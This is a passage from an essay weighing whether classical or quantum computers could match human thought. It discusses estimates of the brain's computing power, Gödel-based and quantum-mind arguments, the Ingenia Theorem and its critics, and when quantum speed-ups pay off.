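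*The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) soon undercut that estimate by matching the spikes of a detailed model of the same type of neuron with a few thousand parameters, where the earlier approach had needed millions. Its model needed fewer because it included features of real neurons, such as memory that fades at different speeds. At two FLOP per parameter, a model with 5,000 parameters that updates every millisecond needs about 10⁷ FLOP/s, or roughly 10¹⁸ for 86 billion neurons. This is above Carlsmith's range and a thousand times lower than Dettmers's figure. The calculation is rough, since it treats every neuron as a large cortical one, and both networks imitated a simulation rather than a living cell. The 2020 and 2023 networks imitated the same type of neuron, so the compute estimate depends heavily on how the imitating network is designed.

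Complicated neurons may still be useful. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) trained networks in which they could adjust the complexity of each unit to add spoken digits and to predict text from Wikipedia. With the total number of parameters fixed, the best networks lay between the extremes of many simple units and a few very complex ones, and a larger budget favoured both more units and more complex ones. They also found an intermediate optimum when they fixed the number of FLOP instead. Dettmers can take this as a sign that evolution had good reason to make neurons complicated. It doesn't raise the estimate of the brain's total computing, because under a fixed budget, more complex units mean fewer of them.

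A neuron whose response depends on combinations of inputs can look, from outside, as if it simply adds them up. *How Long Is the Coast of a Neuron?* (Dehghani, 2026) shows this with an invented neuron that has six inputs on two branches and is more likely to fire when all three inputs on a branch are active together. An additive model captures 55 percent of the available information when an observer sees every input, 81 percent when the observer sees only the branches, and 99 percent when the observer sees only the cell body. The paper also discusses a recent analysis in which direct links to relatively few other recorded cells explained more than 90 percent of the uncertainty about a neuron's activity in mice, and 62 percent in a small worm. Because coarse measurements can hide what happens inside a neuron, this result doesn't show that neurons do little more than add up their inputs. The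 example therefore removes one argument for a low estimate of the brain's computation without supporting a high one.

### Why the argument needs a lower bound

If Dettmers were right that simulating the brain takes 10²¹ FLOP/s, that much computing would be enough to match human abilities, because a faithful simulation would have them all. But some other program might match them with less, so the figure is only an upper bound on the computing required. To show that classical computers will fall short, Dettmers needs a lower bound, an amount of computing below which no program could do what people do.

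Carlsmith compares the problem to building a bridge when only one bridge exists to learn from. Counting its bricks gives a number that is enough, but not the smallest number that would work.

The "lower bound" that Dettmers claims is on the computation needed for a fuller simulation of the brain, one that includes the chemistry he left out, so matching human abilities could take less.

Real lower bounds are hard to establish because they must hold for every possible program, including those nobody has thought of. A reader of Byrnes's reply suggested asking instead how fast a person can imitate a computer. People can carry out a program by hand, so a machine that matches them at everything must do arithmetic at least as fast as a person with a pencil. This bound is valid but, at well under one FLOP/s, too low to be useful.

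Dettmers argues from evolution, though without a proof, that the brain's methods are close to the best possible. Christiano, in conversation with Carlsmith, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are nearly as efficient as possible and use most of its resources. If that is true, estimates of the brain's computing power are evidence about the fewest FLOP a computer needs. But the brain evolved under constraints that engineers do not share. It had to be made of slow, unreliable parts, fit into a skull, run on food, be described in a limited genome and evolve from earlier designs. Even if the brain were the best possible under those constraints, it could be a poor guide to the fewest FLOP a computer needs.

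Dettmers objects that nobody could ever disprove the existence of a better algorithm. This is a fair objection to anyone who simply assumes that one will be found, but it also weakens his own position. Saying that human-level AI is impossible on classical computers means claiming that no such algorithm exists, which requires more proof than leaving the question open.

A low estimate can fail as an upper bound if the brain model behind it omits something essential, because such a model would not have human abilities at any speed. Nobody has yet built a simulation of the 302-neuron worm *C. elegans* that behaves like the real animal across a wide range of conditions, even though researchers have had a map of its connections since 1986. So 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is a reasonable guess at how much computation would be enough, but it could be too low.

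### A lifetime of computing

The choice of estimate also changes how present AI training compares with human experience. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds. A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, and one that does 10²¹ FLOP/s performs 10³⁰. The largest published estimate for training an AI model is about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 500 times the lower total and 1/2,000 of the higher one.

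If the lower figure is right, developers have already used far more computation to train one model than a person's brain performs while growing up. Where such a model still falls short of humans, its learning methods may be worse or its training data may be the wrong kind, even though it is trained on far more text than any person reads, but a lack of computation is not the reason. If the higher figure is right, developers would have to enlarge their training runs 2,000-fold to match one upbringing, which could take more money and electricity than they can find.

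Neither total is a requirement, because the calculation leaves out the structure that evolution gave a newborn's brain and counts every second of sleep and idleness as training.

The gap between the estimates matters even more for running a finished model than for training it, because developers pay for training once, however many copies they run, but pay for inference every time. At the lower estimate, one chip that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could in principle run the equivalent of one brain. At the higher estimate, it would take a million such chips to replace each person.

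### Efficiency and possibility

In 2020, Dettmers cited the brain's 20-watt power use and dense wiring as arguments against a silicon copy. These concern how efficiently the brain computes, but don't settle whether a less efficient machine could do the same work. The brain's efficiency also depends on the disputed estimate of how much it computes. At 20 watts, it performs 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule if it does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and a million times more if it does 10²¹ FLOP/s.

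Unlike a brain, which has to fit inside a skull, a data centre can spread its heat over a whole building, although signals then travel further and take more time and energy. It also has far more power available. The supercomputer Tianhe-2 draws 24 megawatts, enough to run 1.2 million brains.

Energy efficiency matters mainly because it affects cost. At Tianhe-2's highest electricity bill, $100,000 a day, one kilowatt costs about $4 a day. A machine that did a professional's work on one kilowatt would use 50 times as much power as the brain but cost far less to run than a salary. A machine that needed 24 megawatts to replace one worker would match people in ability but cost more than the worker. It would not meet a definition that includes cost, such as AI Impacts', but it would disprove the claim that classical computers cannot do what people do.

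## Whether human thought does something classical computers cannot

Every estimate of the brain's computing power in FLOP/s assumes that a classical computer could do the brain's work if it were fast enough. Some people reject this assumption. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argues that no program can achieve human understanding. Others suspect that the brain relies on quantum effects that no classical machine can use. A group led by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij accepts that thought is a form of computation, but claims to have proved that machine learning cannot produce it in a feasible time.

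Dettmers does not use any of these arguments. They matter because, if one were correct, classical computers could fall short of humans no matter how good the chips became. Most would also apply to quantum computers.

### Gödel's theorem and mathematical insight

A formal system consists of axioms and rules precise enough for a computer to list everything that follows from them. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to build, for any such system that includes ordinary arithmetic, a sentence G that in effect means "this system does not prove G". If the system proved G, G would be false. So a sound system, one that proves only truths, does not prove G, and G is therefore true.

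The philosopher J. R. Lucas based an argument about minds on this theorem in 1961. *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025), an essay that favours the argument, sets out its steps, which amount to the following:

1. Suppose that a human mind is equivalent to some formal system, M.
2. There is then a sentence G(M) that is true but that M cannot prove.
3. A human being can recognise that G(M) is true.
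4. The mind can therefore do something M cannot, so the two are not equivalent. The same goes for any other system.

Penrose's version uses programs instead of proofs. Suppose a procedure, A, contains every reliable method mathematicians have for showing that a computation will never stop. The programs that take one number as input can be listed as C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on. A takes two numbers, q and n, and stops only if program C_q, given n, runs forever. If both numbers are n, A(n, n) depends on only one number, so it must be one of the programs on the list, say C_k. When n is k, A(k, k) and C_k(k) are the same computation. If this computation stopped, A would have shown that it runs forever, which is a contradiction, so it must run forever. A mathematician can follow this reasoning and learn that C_k(k) runs forever, but A can never show it, so A does not contain every reliable method.

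Penrose's reasoning shows only that C_k(k) runs forever *if A is reliable*. A computer can derive that conditional statement too, and mathematicians have used software to check complete proofs of Gödel's theorems. To conclude that C_k(k) runs forever, a person also has to know that A is reliable. There may be good grounds for thinking that a short list of textbook axioms is reliable. But A is supposed to contain all of a mathematician's own reasoning, and nobody has seen such a program or could be expected to read it.

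People also have little reason to be confident that their own reasoning is consistent (free of contradictions). Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, published axioms he believed were sound, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him with a contradiction that followed from them. Gödel's second theorem further weakens Lucas and Penrose's argument, because it states that no consistent system of the relevant kind can prove its own consistency. If a mathematician were such a system, we would expect her to be unable to prove that her own reasoning was consistent.

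The philosopher C. H. Whiteley illustrated the problem in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction, but this doesn't show that Lucas is a machine or that everyone else isn't.

Penrose tried to repair the argument in 1994. Suppose a person believed that she was a system, F. If she also trusted her own reasoning, she would trust F together with the statement "I am F". She could then see that the Gödel sentence of this enlarged system was true, although the system, which describes everything she believes, could not prove it. Penrose concluded from this contradiction that she could not be F. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, replied that the contradiction comes from her belief that her own reasoning is sound, and that a mind with that belief would reach a contradiction whether or not it was a machine.

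Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion from his theorem, that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems people can never solve. He hoped the first was true, but the theorem doesn't rule out the second.

*Paradigms for computation*, an online essay, says it is too early to declare Lucas and Penrose empirically wrong, but calls the progress of computers in mathematics a strong sign that they are. This progress doesn't directly refute their argument, because Penrose never denied that a computer could prove many theorems. But it makes the argument less relevant to whether computers can compete with people, since a machine could prove more theorems than any mathematician and still fail to prove the one sentence that Gödel's method produces for it.

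Non-computability also matters little here for a more general reason. A person lives for a limited time and can tell apart only a limited number of sights and sounds, so a finite table could in principle list what that person would do after every possible history, and a program could look up the answers. Aaronson made this point in his 2011 essay on complexity and philosophy. The table would be far too large to build, so the important question is whether a compact program can produce the same behaviour in a reasonable number of steps, and Gödel's theorem has no bearing on that question.

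If Penrose is right anyway, quantum computers don't help, because classical computers can compute everything they can. He accepts that the brain obeys the laws of physics, so he needs a physical process that no program can calculate. Existing quantum theory has no such process, so he looks to a future theory that would combine quantum mechanics with gravity. On his view, a machine would need hardware based on this undiscovered physics to do everything human thought does.

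### Microtubules and the decay of quantum states

Quantum mechanics holds molecules together and makes transistors work, so the brain is a quantum object in the same sense that a laptop is. Quantum computation is much more demanding because a superposition has to stay isolated from its surroundings long enough for interference to affect the result. Dettmers does not claim that this happens in the brain.

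Penrose and Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist, think it does. In the 1990s they proposed that quantum computation takes place in microtubules, hollow tubes of the protein tubulin. Microtubules are about 25 nanometres wide, give cells their shape and serve as tracks for transport inside them. In their theory, called orchestrated objective reduction, each tubulin molecule can be in a superposition of two shapes, and many molecules join in a single quantum state.

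In standard quantum theory, contact with the environment destroys the superposition. Penrose thinks that a superposition also ends by itself, after a time of about

τ ≈ ħ / E

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the two arrangements of matter. The more matter the superposition involves, the sooner it ends. Penrose and Hameroff identify each such event with a moment of conscious experience, and they believe that no program can calculate its outcome. To match a common brain rhythm of 40 cycles per second, a superposition has to last about 25 milliseconds. This requires an E of about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules, for which they need billions of tubulin molecules in the same superposition.

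It is hard to keep so many molecules isolated in warm, salty water. Each ion or water molecule that hits the system carries away information about the system's state, and the amplitudes can then no longer interfere, a process physicists call decoherence.

In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated how quickly quantum superpositions in the brain would decay. A neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing would have about a million sodium ions in two places at once, roughly 10 nanometres apart. Collisions would destroy this state in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. If a microtubule had a kink-like disturbance in two places at once, 24 nanometres apart, the electric forces of nearby ions would destroy that state in about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Thought and perception take roughly a thousandth to a tenth of a second, so even the microtubule state would decay at least ten billion times too fast to play a part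 in them.

Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had calculated the lifetime of a travelling kink, which is not part of their theory. Their theory has proteins in two slightly different shapes, which are much less than 24 nanometres apart. After correcting for this and for the electrical properties of the material, they calculated a lifetime of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They also objected that in Tegmark's formula quantum states last longer at higher temperatures, the opposite of what experimenters find. They argued that a gel around the microtubules could protect them by ordering the nearby water, which would extend the lifetime to between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹ seconds.

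The objection to Tegmark's model is fair, and his 10⁻¹³ seconds is not a reliable figure for Penrose and Hameroff's actual theory. But the corrected figure is still 250 to 2,500 times shorter than the required 25 milliseconds. Ordered water would have to provide as much protection as they suppose to close the rest of the gap, and they argued that this might happen in a cell but did not measure it.

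Other problems don't depend on the rate of decoherence. In 2009, Laura McKemmish and colleagues argued that tubulin can't switch shapes back and forth as the theory requires, because the switch depends on a chemical reaction that releases energy. The idea of gravitational collapse, in its simplest form, implies that charged particles should give off faint radiation. In 2020, Sandro Donadi and colleagues reported that a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy had found less radiation than this form predicts. Penrose favours a version that predicts no such radiation, so the result doesn't rule it out, but the lack of radiation also makes his version harder to test.

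### Recent experiments

Two experiments published in 2024 are often cited to support the microtubule theory. Sana Khan and colleagues gave rats the drug epothilone B, which binds to microtubules and stabilises them, and then the anaesthetic gas isoflurane. They measured how long each rat took to lose the reflex that turns it upright when it is placed on its back. With the drug, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average, a large effect compared with the variation between animals. This suggests that isoflurane acts partly through microtubules. The result is weak evidence for quantum states, because microtubules also carry materials around the neuron and support its structure, so a drug that affects them could change the response to an anaesthetic by classical means.

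Nathan Babcock and colleagues found that intact microtubules re-emitted a larger share of the ultraviolet light they absorbed than separate tubulin molecules did. Tryptophan, an amino acid in tubulin, absorbs and re-emits this light. The researchers attribute the difference to superradiance, a quantum effect in which many molecules emit light together. The experiment took place at room temperature, so it weakens the general claim that collective quantum effects can't survive in warm biological material. But the microtubules were in a laboratory solution, the light came from an outside source, and nothing in the experiment stored or processed information.

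In 2015, the physicist Matthew Fisher proposed a different mechanism that takes more account of decoherence. It relies on the nuclear spin of phosphorus, a magnetic property of the atom's nucleus, because that spin barely interacts with its surroundings. When an enzyme splits a molecule that contains two phosphorus atoms, the spins of the two halves could become entangled, meaning that they share a quantum state that cannot be described as two separate ones. Fisher suggested that the halves end up in small clusters of calcium and phosphate, called Posner molecules, which protect the spins. Whether two clusters bind would depend on their spins. Once bound, they would dissolve and release calcium, which makes neurons more likely to fire. Entangled spins could therefore coordinate neurons that are far apart.

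Fisher thought the spins might stay entangled for as long as a day. Thomas Player and Peter Hore calculated in 2018 that the entanglement could last at most 37 minutes, and probably much less. Shivang Agarwal and colleagues reported in 2023 that it would decay in under a second in Posner molecules, although it might last for minutes in smaller clusters. Even a second is a long time for a neuron, so decoherence is a less serious objection to Fisher's proposal than to the microtubule theory. But Fisher's proposal has more steps that could fail, and all of them have to work inside living cells.

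Joshua Straub, Fisher and colleagues tested one step in 2025. They added either lithium-6 or lithium-7 to solutions in which calcium phosphate forms particles. The two isotopes have nearly identical chemistry but different nuclear spins. Lithium-7 produced more particles under certain conditions. Fisher had predicted that nuclear spin would have an influence, which would explain the result, but lithium-7 is also about 17 percent heavier, and that can change how fast a reaction runs. The experiment took place in a test tube and did not detect entanglement.

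None of these experiments tested whether a neuron computes anything with a superposition. Human abilities don't suggest that neurons do this. The best-known strength of quantum computers is factoring large numbers, which people do very badly without a classical computer.

If the brain ran a large quantum computation, a classical computer might need an exponential number of steps to imitate it, and quantum hardware would be the natural way to match human ability. This is the only argument in this area that would support the exception Dettmers made for quantum computers in 2020, but he rejects the premise that the brain runs such a computation.

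### The binding problem

The philosopher David Pearce claims that digital computers will never efficiently do complex real-world tasks that require solving the binding problem. The problem is to explain how a person sees a single red ball rolling past when different groups of neurons respond to its colour, shape and movement. Pearce thinks that separate neurons or bits can never add up to a unified experience, whereas a quantum superposition is already a single state. He accepts that superpositions of neurons decay extremely fast, but he thinks each one is a brief unified experience. He has proposed experiments to look for their interference patterns.

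Pearce's claim treats two problems as one. The practical problem is keeping track of which colour belongs to which shape, so that a system doesn't mistake a red ball and a blue cube for a blue ball and a red cube. A classical computer can do this by storing each object's features together or by labelling them. The other problem is explaining why seeing the ball feels like anything and why the experience is unified, though a machine might catch the ball without having any experiences.

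To show that classical machines will perform worse, Pearce needs to identify a task that requires unified experience and that no classical process can do efficiently. Such a task is hard to find because the superpositions are so short-lived. If each lasts 10⁻¹³ seconds, ten billion would come and go during a single spike, which lasts about a millisecond. Pearce would have to explain how such brief states could affect when a neuron fires. Since his claim is about efficiency in real tasks, competent robots would count against it even if nobody could tell whether they were conscious.

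### A proof that learning human behaviour is infeasible

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) avoid these difficulties by granting that human thought is computation. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they claim to prove that the search for a program that behaves like a person takes an infeasible amount of time. They call the result the Ingenia Theorem, after Dr. Ingenia, an imaginary engineer who tries to build human-like AI from data.

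Dr. Ingenia can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, a description of which behaviours people might show in which situations and how often. Each example pairs a situation, s, with a behaviour, b. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that picks behaviours people might actually show. In symbols, A must satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

where B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set that is appropriate in situation s, and n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. If 2 of 10 behaviours are appropriate, guessing succeeds 20 percent of the time, and Dr. Ingenia has to do slightly better. How much better is given by ε(n), which may shrink as situations become more complex, though no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. With ε(n) = 1/n and situations of 1,000 bits,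 20.1 percent would be enough. She doesn't even have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success is not negligible.

The hypothetical engineer also has perfect data, can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented, and is guaranteed that a suitable program exists. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the problem is infeasible under these generous conditions, it must be even harder for real engineers with messy data.

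Their proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of sample bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, with a promise that either a short, efficient program predicts every label perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to determine which is true. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as any of them. Most computer scientists believe no fast method exists for such problems, though nobody has proved it.

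Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance by treating the bit strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, running the method several times, and testing each resulting program on new samples. If the best program clearly beat a coin toss, a perfect program must exist. Otherwise, none does. The learning method would therefore give a fast solution to an NP-hard problem, which is supposed to be impossible, so the method can't exist.

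Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that human-like AI is so unlikely within the next few decades that claims that it is inevitable are false. They call current systems "decoys" that look human-like only because nobody has tested them carefully enough, and they expect such systems to be wrong in exponentially many situations.

### Which distributions the theorem covers

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) that the letter D first stands for human behaviour and then, in the proof, for any distribution at all. Perfect-vs-Chance includes labels that someone could have chosen to be as confusing as possible. A method that learns human behaviour might fail on these, so it need not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and the contradiction doesn't follow. If Dr. Ingenia's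 method has to work for every distribution, the proof holds, but it shows only that no fast method can learn everything. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some functions are infeasible to learn.

Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. A chess player's moves follow the rules of chess, and photographs have edges, surfaces and objects. Guerzhoy points out that replacing "AGI" in the proof with "image recognition in ImageNet", a standard collection of labelled photographs, would not change the mathematics. The proof would then show that computers can't feasibly learn to classify those photographs, but they have done so since 2012.

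A further problem is that hardness in this sense applies to a family of problems, never to a single case. If D is fixed as human behaviour and some program imitates it well enough, as the theorem assumes, then there is also a "learning method" that ignores the data and prints that program. Nobody knows how to write this method, but by the definitions of complexity theory it exists and is fast. The theorem can therefore reach its conclusion only by covering many distributions, most of which have nothing to do with people.

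Guerzhoy considers whether the proof could be repaired by assuming that people can carry out any algorithm in their heads, so that some human behaviour is infeasible to learn. But working memory is small, and people use pen and paper for long calculations. Learning becomes easier if the data include the written steps, and the problem may become unnatural if they don't. For example, a machine can't predict the messages of a person who encrypts them with a secret random key, but other people can't either, so this doesn't show that machines are worse than people.

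A repaired proof would also have to address inductive bias, the assumptions that make a learner favour some patterns over others. All learners perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, but one can do much better than others on a particular kind of problem, as convolutional networks do on photographs. The proof would need to show that no learner has a bias suited to human behaviour. Guerzhoy claims only that the theorem leaves the question open, not that anyone will find such a learner or that AGI is achievable.

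Children are a difficult case for the theorem's intended reading. If thought is computation, a child is a computing system that learns to behave like the adults around it from a limited number of examples. A head start from evolution would not resolve the difficulty, because Dr. Ingenia may use any method, including one with the same head start built in.

Existing systems also pose a problem for the argument, because it sets such a low standard for success. Language models choose the next word from tens of thousands of possibilities, and they match human writing far more often than random guessing would. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that success in simple situations will not carry over to complex ones. Success at one value of n can't refute a theorem about what happens as n grows, but for the same reason the theorem can't establish at what level of complexity failures should begin.

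Van Rooij and Guest still treat the theorem as established in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where they write that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI by machine learning. They don't cite Guerzhoy. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), which sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they invoke, comes to a conclusion closer to his. It concludes that even the arguments that can be stated formally are far from being proofs, usually because cognitive science isn't developed enough to supply the definitions or because results about the worst case don't cover the average case.

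A learner can also use probabilities to model the parts of its data that it can't predict. Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, distinguishes between distributions that are easy to sample from and distributions whose probabilities are easy to calculate. A distribution can be easy to sample from even when its probabilities are hard to calculate. For example, a program can quickly produce a string of digits that looks random to anyone who doesn't know the secret number it started from. A learner that can't discover that number can still sensibly give every digit the same probability. Fortnow argues that models cope with complex data in this way. People are presumably in the same position when they guess what someone else will do next.

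The theorem also concerns imitation, which a machine doesn't need to outcompete people. The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without any human games, and it plays better than people partly because it doesn't play like them. A proof that nobody could copy human behaviour would not show that machines must do worse at human work.

### Hard problems and good enough answers

Similar arguments about intractability predate the Ingenia Theorem. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, reconstructs one made by critics such as the technologist Ramez Naam. In this argument, most tasks that need intelligence are NP-hard or worse, so any agent can solve only small versions of them. Even the best AI would therefore solve only slightly larger versions than people can, gain slightly more from doing so, and have little effect on the world.

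Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but disputes nearly all of them. NP-hardness concerns only a problem's worst cases and exact solutions. A standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route that visits every city on a list and returns home. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes, and the number grows rapidly as cities are added. Yet programs have found the exact shortest route for a case with 85,900 cities. For a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world, they have come within 0.05 percent of the best possible length, which is close enough for delivery companies.

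Engineers can also change the problem. If a warehouse robot navigates poorly, for example, they can put barcodes on the floor for it to follow. Speed also matters, even when two agents face the same limits. Complexity theory by design leaves out how fast a machine performs each step, but a machine that runs thousands of times faster than another can handle considerably larger problems before they become too hard for it. Gwern notes that chess and Go are computationally hard in exactly the sense these critics mean, and that computers beat people at both.

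Complexity theory applies to people too. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* points out that choosing a rational action given one's picture of the situation, a basic problem for any agent, is NP-hard or worse in its general form. Brains can't be solving it exactly, so people must rely on shortcuts that work well enough in the situations they usually meet. Šekrst (2020) compares computer methods with the way people handle NP-complete problems, the hardest problems within NP, and argues that human-level AI may not need exact solutions either. In a passage that Gwern quotes, Aaronson likewise concludes that machines would only need imperfect shortcuts that are better than ours to outcompete us.

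This reply removes an obstacle but doesn't guarantee that classical computers will outcompete humans. Good shortcuts exist for delivery routes and chess, but someone would have to find shortcuts for each kind of human work, or a method that discovers them. Whether that happens is a practical question about data, computing power and engineering.

Even if the Ingenia Theorem did hold for human behaviour, it would give almost the same reason to reject human-level AI on quantum computers as on classical ones. Dr. Ingenia can use any method, including a quantum computer. If a quantum computer could learn human behaviour quickly, the same steps as before would turn it into a fast quantum method for Perfect-vs-Chance, and so for every problem in NP. Most experts believe that no such method exists, although this too is unproved. A quantum computer needs about 2ⁿᐟ² steps to search blindly through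 2ⁿ possibilities. With n = 200, this reduces 10⁶⁰ steps to 10³⁰, which would still take 40,000 years at a billion billion steps per second.

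## What quantum computers would add

Quantum computers can compute only functions that classical computers can also compute, but they need fewer steps for some problems. The reduction can be enormous, as in factoring, or modest, as in blind search. But each step takes far longer on quantum hardware than on an ordinary chip, so a quantum method with fewer steps can still finish later.

### Which problems gain

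Shor's method for factoring turns the problem into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, one can divide successive powers of 2 by 15. The remainders are 2, 4, 8 and 1, and they repeat every four steps. Raising 2 to half that number of steps gives 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. For a number hundreds of digits long, the pattern is usually far too long for a classical computer to write out. A quantum computer puts all the powers in superposition, and interference cancels the outcomes that don't fit the pattern's length.

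Spiropulu and Neven (2026), in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, estimate that a classical supercomputer would need trillions of years to factor a 2,048-bit number, whereas a quantum computer would need hours. No existing quantum computer is large enough to do this. The speedup is exponential relative to the best known classical method, but a better classical method might exist. *The vast world of quantum advantage* (2025) treats the long failure to find one as strong evidence that the speedup is real.

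Simulating molecules and materials can also become exponentially faster. The number of amplitudes needed to describe a quantum system grows exponentially with the number of particles. This soon overwhelms a classical computer, but a quantum computer can represent them with the amplitudes of its own qubits. But Spiropulu and Neven accept that classical methods can sometimes approximate a molecule's lowest-energy state well, and most researchers believe that finding such states is, in general, hard even for quantum computers.

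Quantum computers speed up blind search only quadratically. Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm starts with an equal superposition of all N possibilities, each having an amplitude of 1/√N. Every step raises the amplitude of the right answer by about 2/√N at first, so the amplitude gets close to 1 after roughly √N steps. With a million possibilities, Grover's algorithm needs about 800 steps, while a classical computer needs half a million on average. Mathematicians have proved that no quantum algorithm can do substantially better without using some structure in the problem.

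Linear algebra, the mathematics of large tables of numbers, is the most attractive target for a quantum speedup in AI because neural networks consist largely of it. In 2009 Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published a quantum algorithm for solving N equations in N unknowns. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of N, and 30 qubits have enough amplitudes to hold a billion unknowns. But the algorithm is this fast only if most coefficients in the equations are zero, small errors in the input don't cause large ones in the answer, and the computer can load the data quickly. The answer is also a quantum state, and reading all N unknowns from it takes at least N measurements. The exponential speedup therefore remains only if a short rule generates the equations and the user wants a summary of the solution, such as an average.

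### When a quadratic speed-up pays off

Suppose a classical computer checks c possibilities per second and a quantum computer performs q search steps per second. Searching N possibilities takes the classical computer about N/c seconds and the quantum computer about √N/q. The two times are equal when √N = c/q, and both machines then need

T = c/q²

seconds. On any smaller problem, the classical computer finishes first. At illustrative rates of c = 10¹⁴ and q = 10⁴, the break-even time is 10⁶ seconds, about 12 days, for a search through 10²⁰ possibilities.

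Because q is squared, a quantum computer that runs ten times slower takes a hundred times as long to break even. If checking a possibility takes 100 operations instead of the one assumed in the formula, both rates fall by a factor of 100 and the break-even time rises to three years. Using a thousand classical chips instead of one multiplies that time by another thousand.

Error correction is the main reason q is so low. *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (Babbush, McClean and colleagues, 2020) estimates that a Toffoli gate would take about 170 microseconds with the surface code, the most widely studied error-correcting scheme. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1, and is roughly comparable to a basic logic operation in a classical chip. A few transistors do such an operation in less than a billionth of a second.

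In one estimate, a search step takes only 100 Toffoli gates, and a classical processor does each gate's work in one clock cycle. The quantum computer would then break even with one processor after 2.4 hours. Breaking even with 3,000 processors would take about a year, and a quantum computer might need thousands of processors just to run its own error correction.

Their more realistic example was simulated annealing, a method that looks for good solutions by making random changes and gradually becoming stricter about which ones to keep. For a problem with 512 variables, they calculated how long the quantum computer would have to run to break even:

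| Speed-up | One classical processor | Classical method 1,000 times faster | Classical method 1,000,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 320 days | 880 years | 880,000 years |
| Cubic | 58 minutes | 1.3 days | 40 days |
| Quartic | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes | 4.9 hours |

The known speed-up for this problem is quadratic, so the other rows only illustrate what larger speed-ups would achieve. If Toffoli gates were a hundred times faster, the 880 years would shrink to 32 days.

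*Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) compares a hypothetical future quantum computer with a single classical chip of the size and technology of an Nvidia A100 GPU. The quantum computer has 10,000 logical qubits (reliable qubits, each encoded in many physical ones) and performs an operation every 10 microseconds. The classical chip, if designed for the task, would do 5.5 × 10¹⁴ multiplications of 16-bit numbers per second, while the quantum computer would do 10,500. For a search that needs one multiplication per step and has a quadratic quantum speedup, the quantum computer would take about two months to catch up with the classical chip (c/q², where c and q are the classical and quantum rates).

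They then calculated how much work each step could contain if the quantum computer had to beat the classical chip within 10⁶ seconds. With a quadratic speed-up, each step could contain 68 logic operations on single bits, but not even one multiplication. A cubic speed-up allows 45,800 multiplications and a quartic one 2.8 million. They concluded that a practical advantage needs at least a cubic or quartic speed-up. This assumes that the classical chip can do many parts of a step at once, which is true of most such problems. If the chip had to do one operation at a time, the quantum computer could do several thousand multiplications per step and still win, even with a quadratic speed-up.

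Later work supports this conclusion for quadratic speed-ups. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026), for instance, examined using Grover's algorithm for the search that secures Bitcoin and found that classical hardware is still faster and cheaper.

Some algorithms may do better than quadratic. *Threshold for Fault-tolerant Quantum Advantage with the Quantum Approximate Optimization Algorithm* (2025) estimated that a quantum computer could beat the best classical solvers on a hard logic problem with 179 variables in a few hours, but would need about 74 million physical qubits. Incudini and Mazzola (2026), in *Practical advantage beyond the quadratic speedup limit with fully-quantum walks*, claim a sixth-degree speed-up for drawing random samples from a model of interacting magnets. Earlier quantum methods chose each random change classically, while theirs uses a quantum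 process for that step too, which lowers the estimated break-even time from about a thousand years to less than a day. They extrapolated the classical running times from systems of 3 to 10 magnets, so the estimate could change a lot at useful sizes. Still, it shows why the case against quadratic speed-ups doesn't rule out quantum help with optimisation in general.

### Quantum machine learning

Running an existing neural network on a quantum computer would be far too slow to be useful. A language model with 100 billion parameters does about 10¹¹ multiplications per token. The future quantum computer that Hoefler and colleagues imagined would do 10,500 multiplications per second, so it would need 110 days to produce one token. Any benefit has to come from a different algorithm that avoids most of this arithmetic.

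Such an algorithm would still have to read the training data. Hoefler and colleagues assume their quantum computer can read one billion bits per second, a ten-thousandth of the classical chip's rate. Reading 10 trillion tokens once, at 16 bits each, would take almost two days. An algorithm that read all the data at every step would need that long for each one. In 2020, Dettmers similarly doubted that anyone could supply a quantum computer with data fast enough for AGI.

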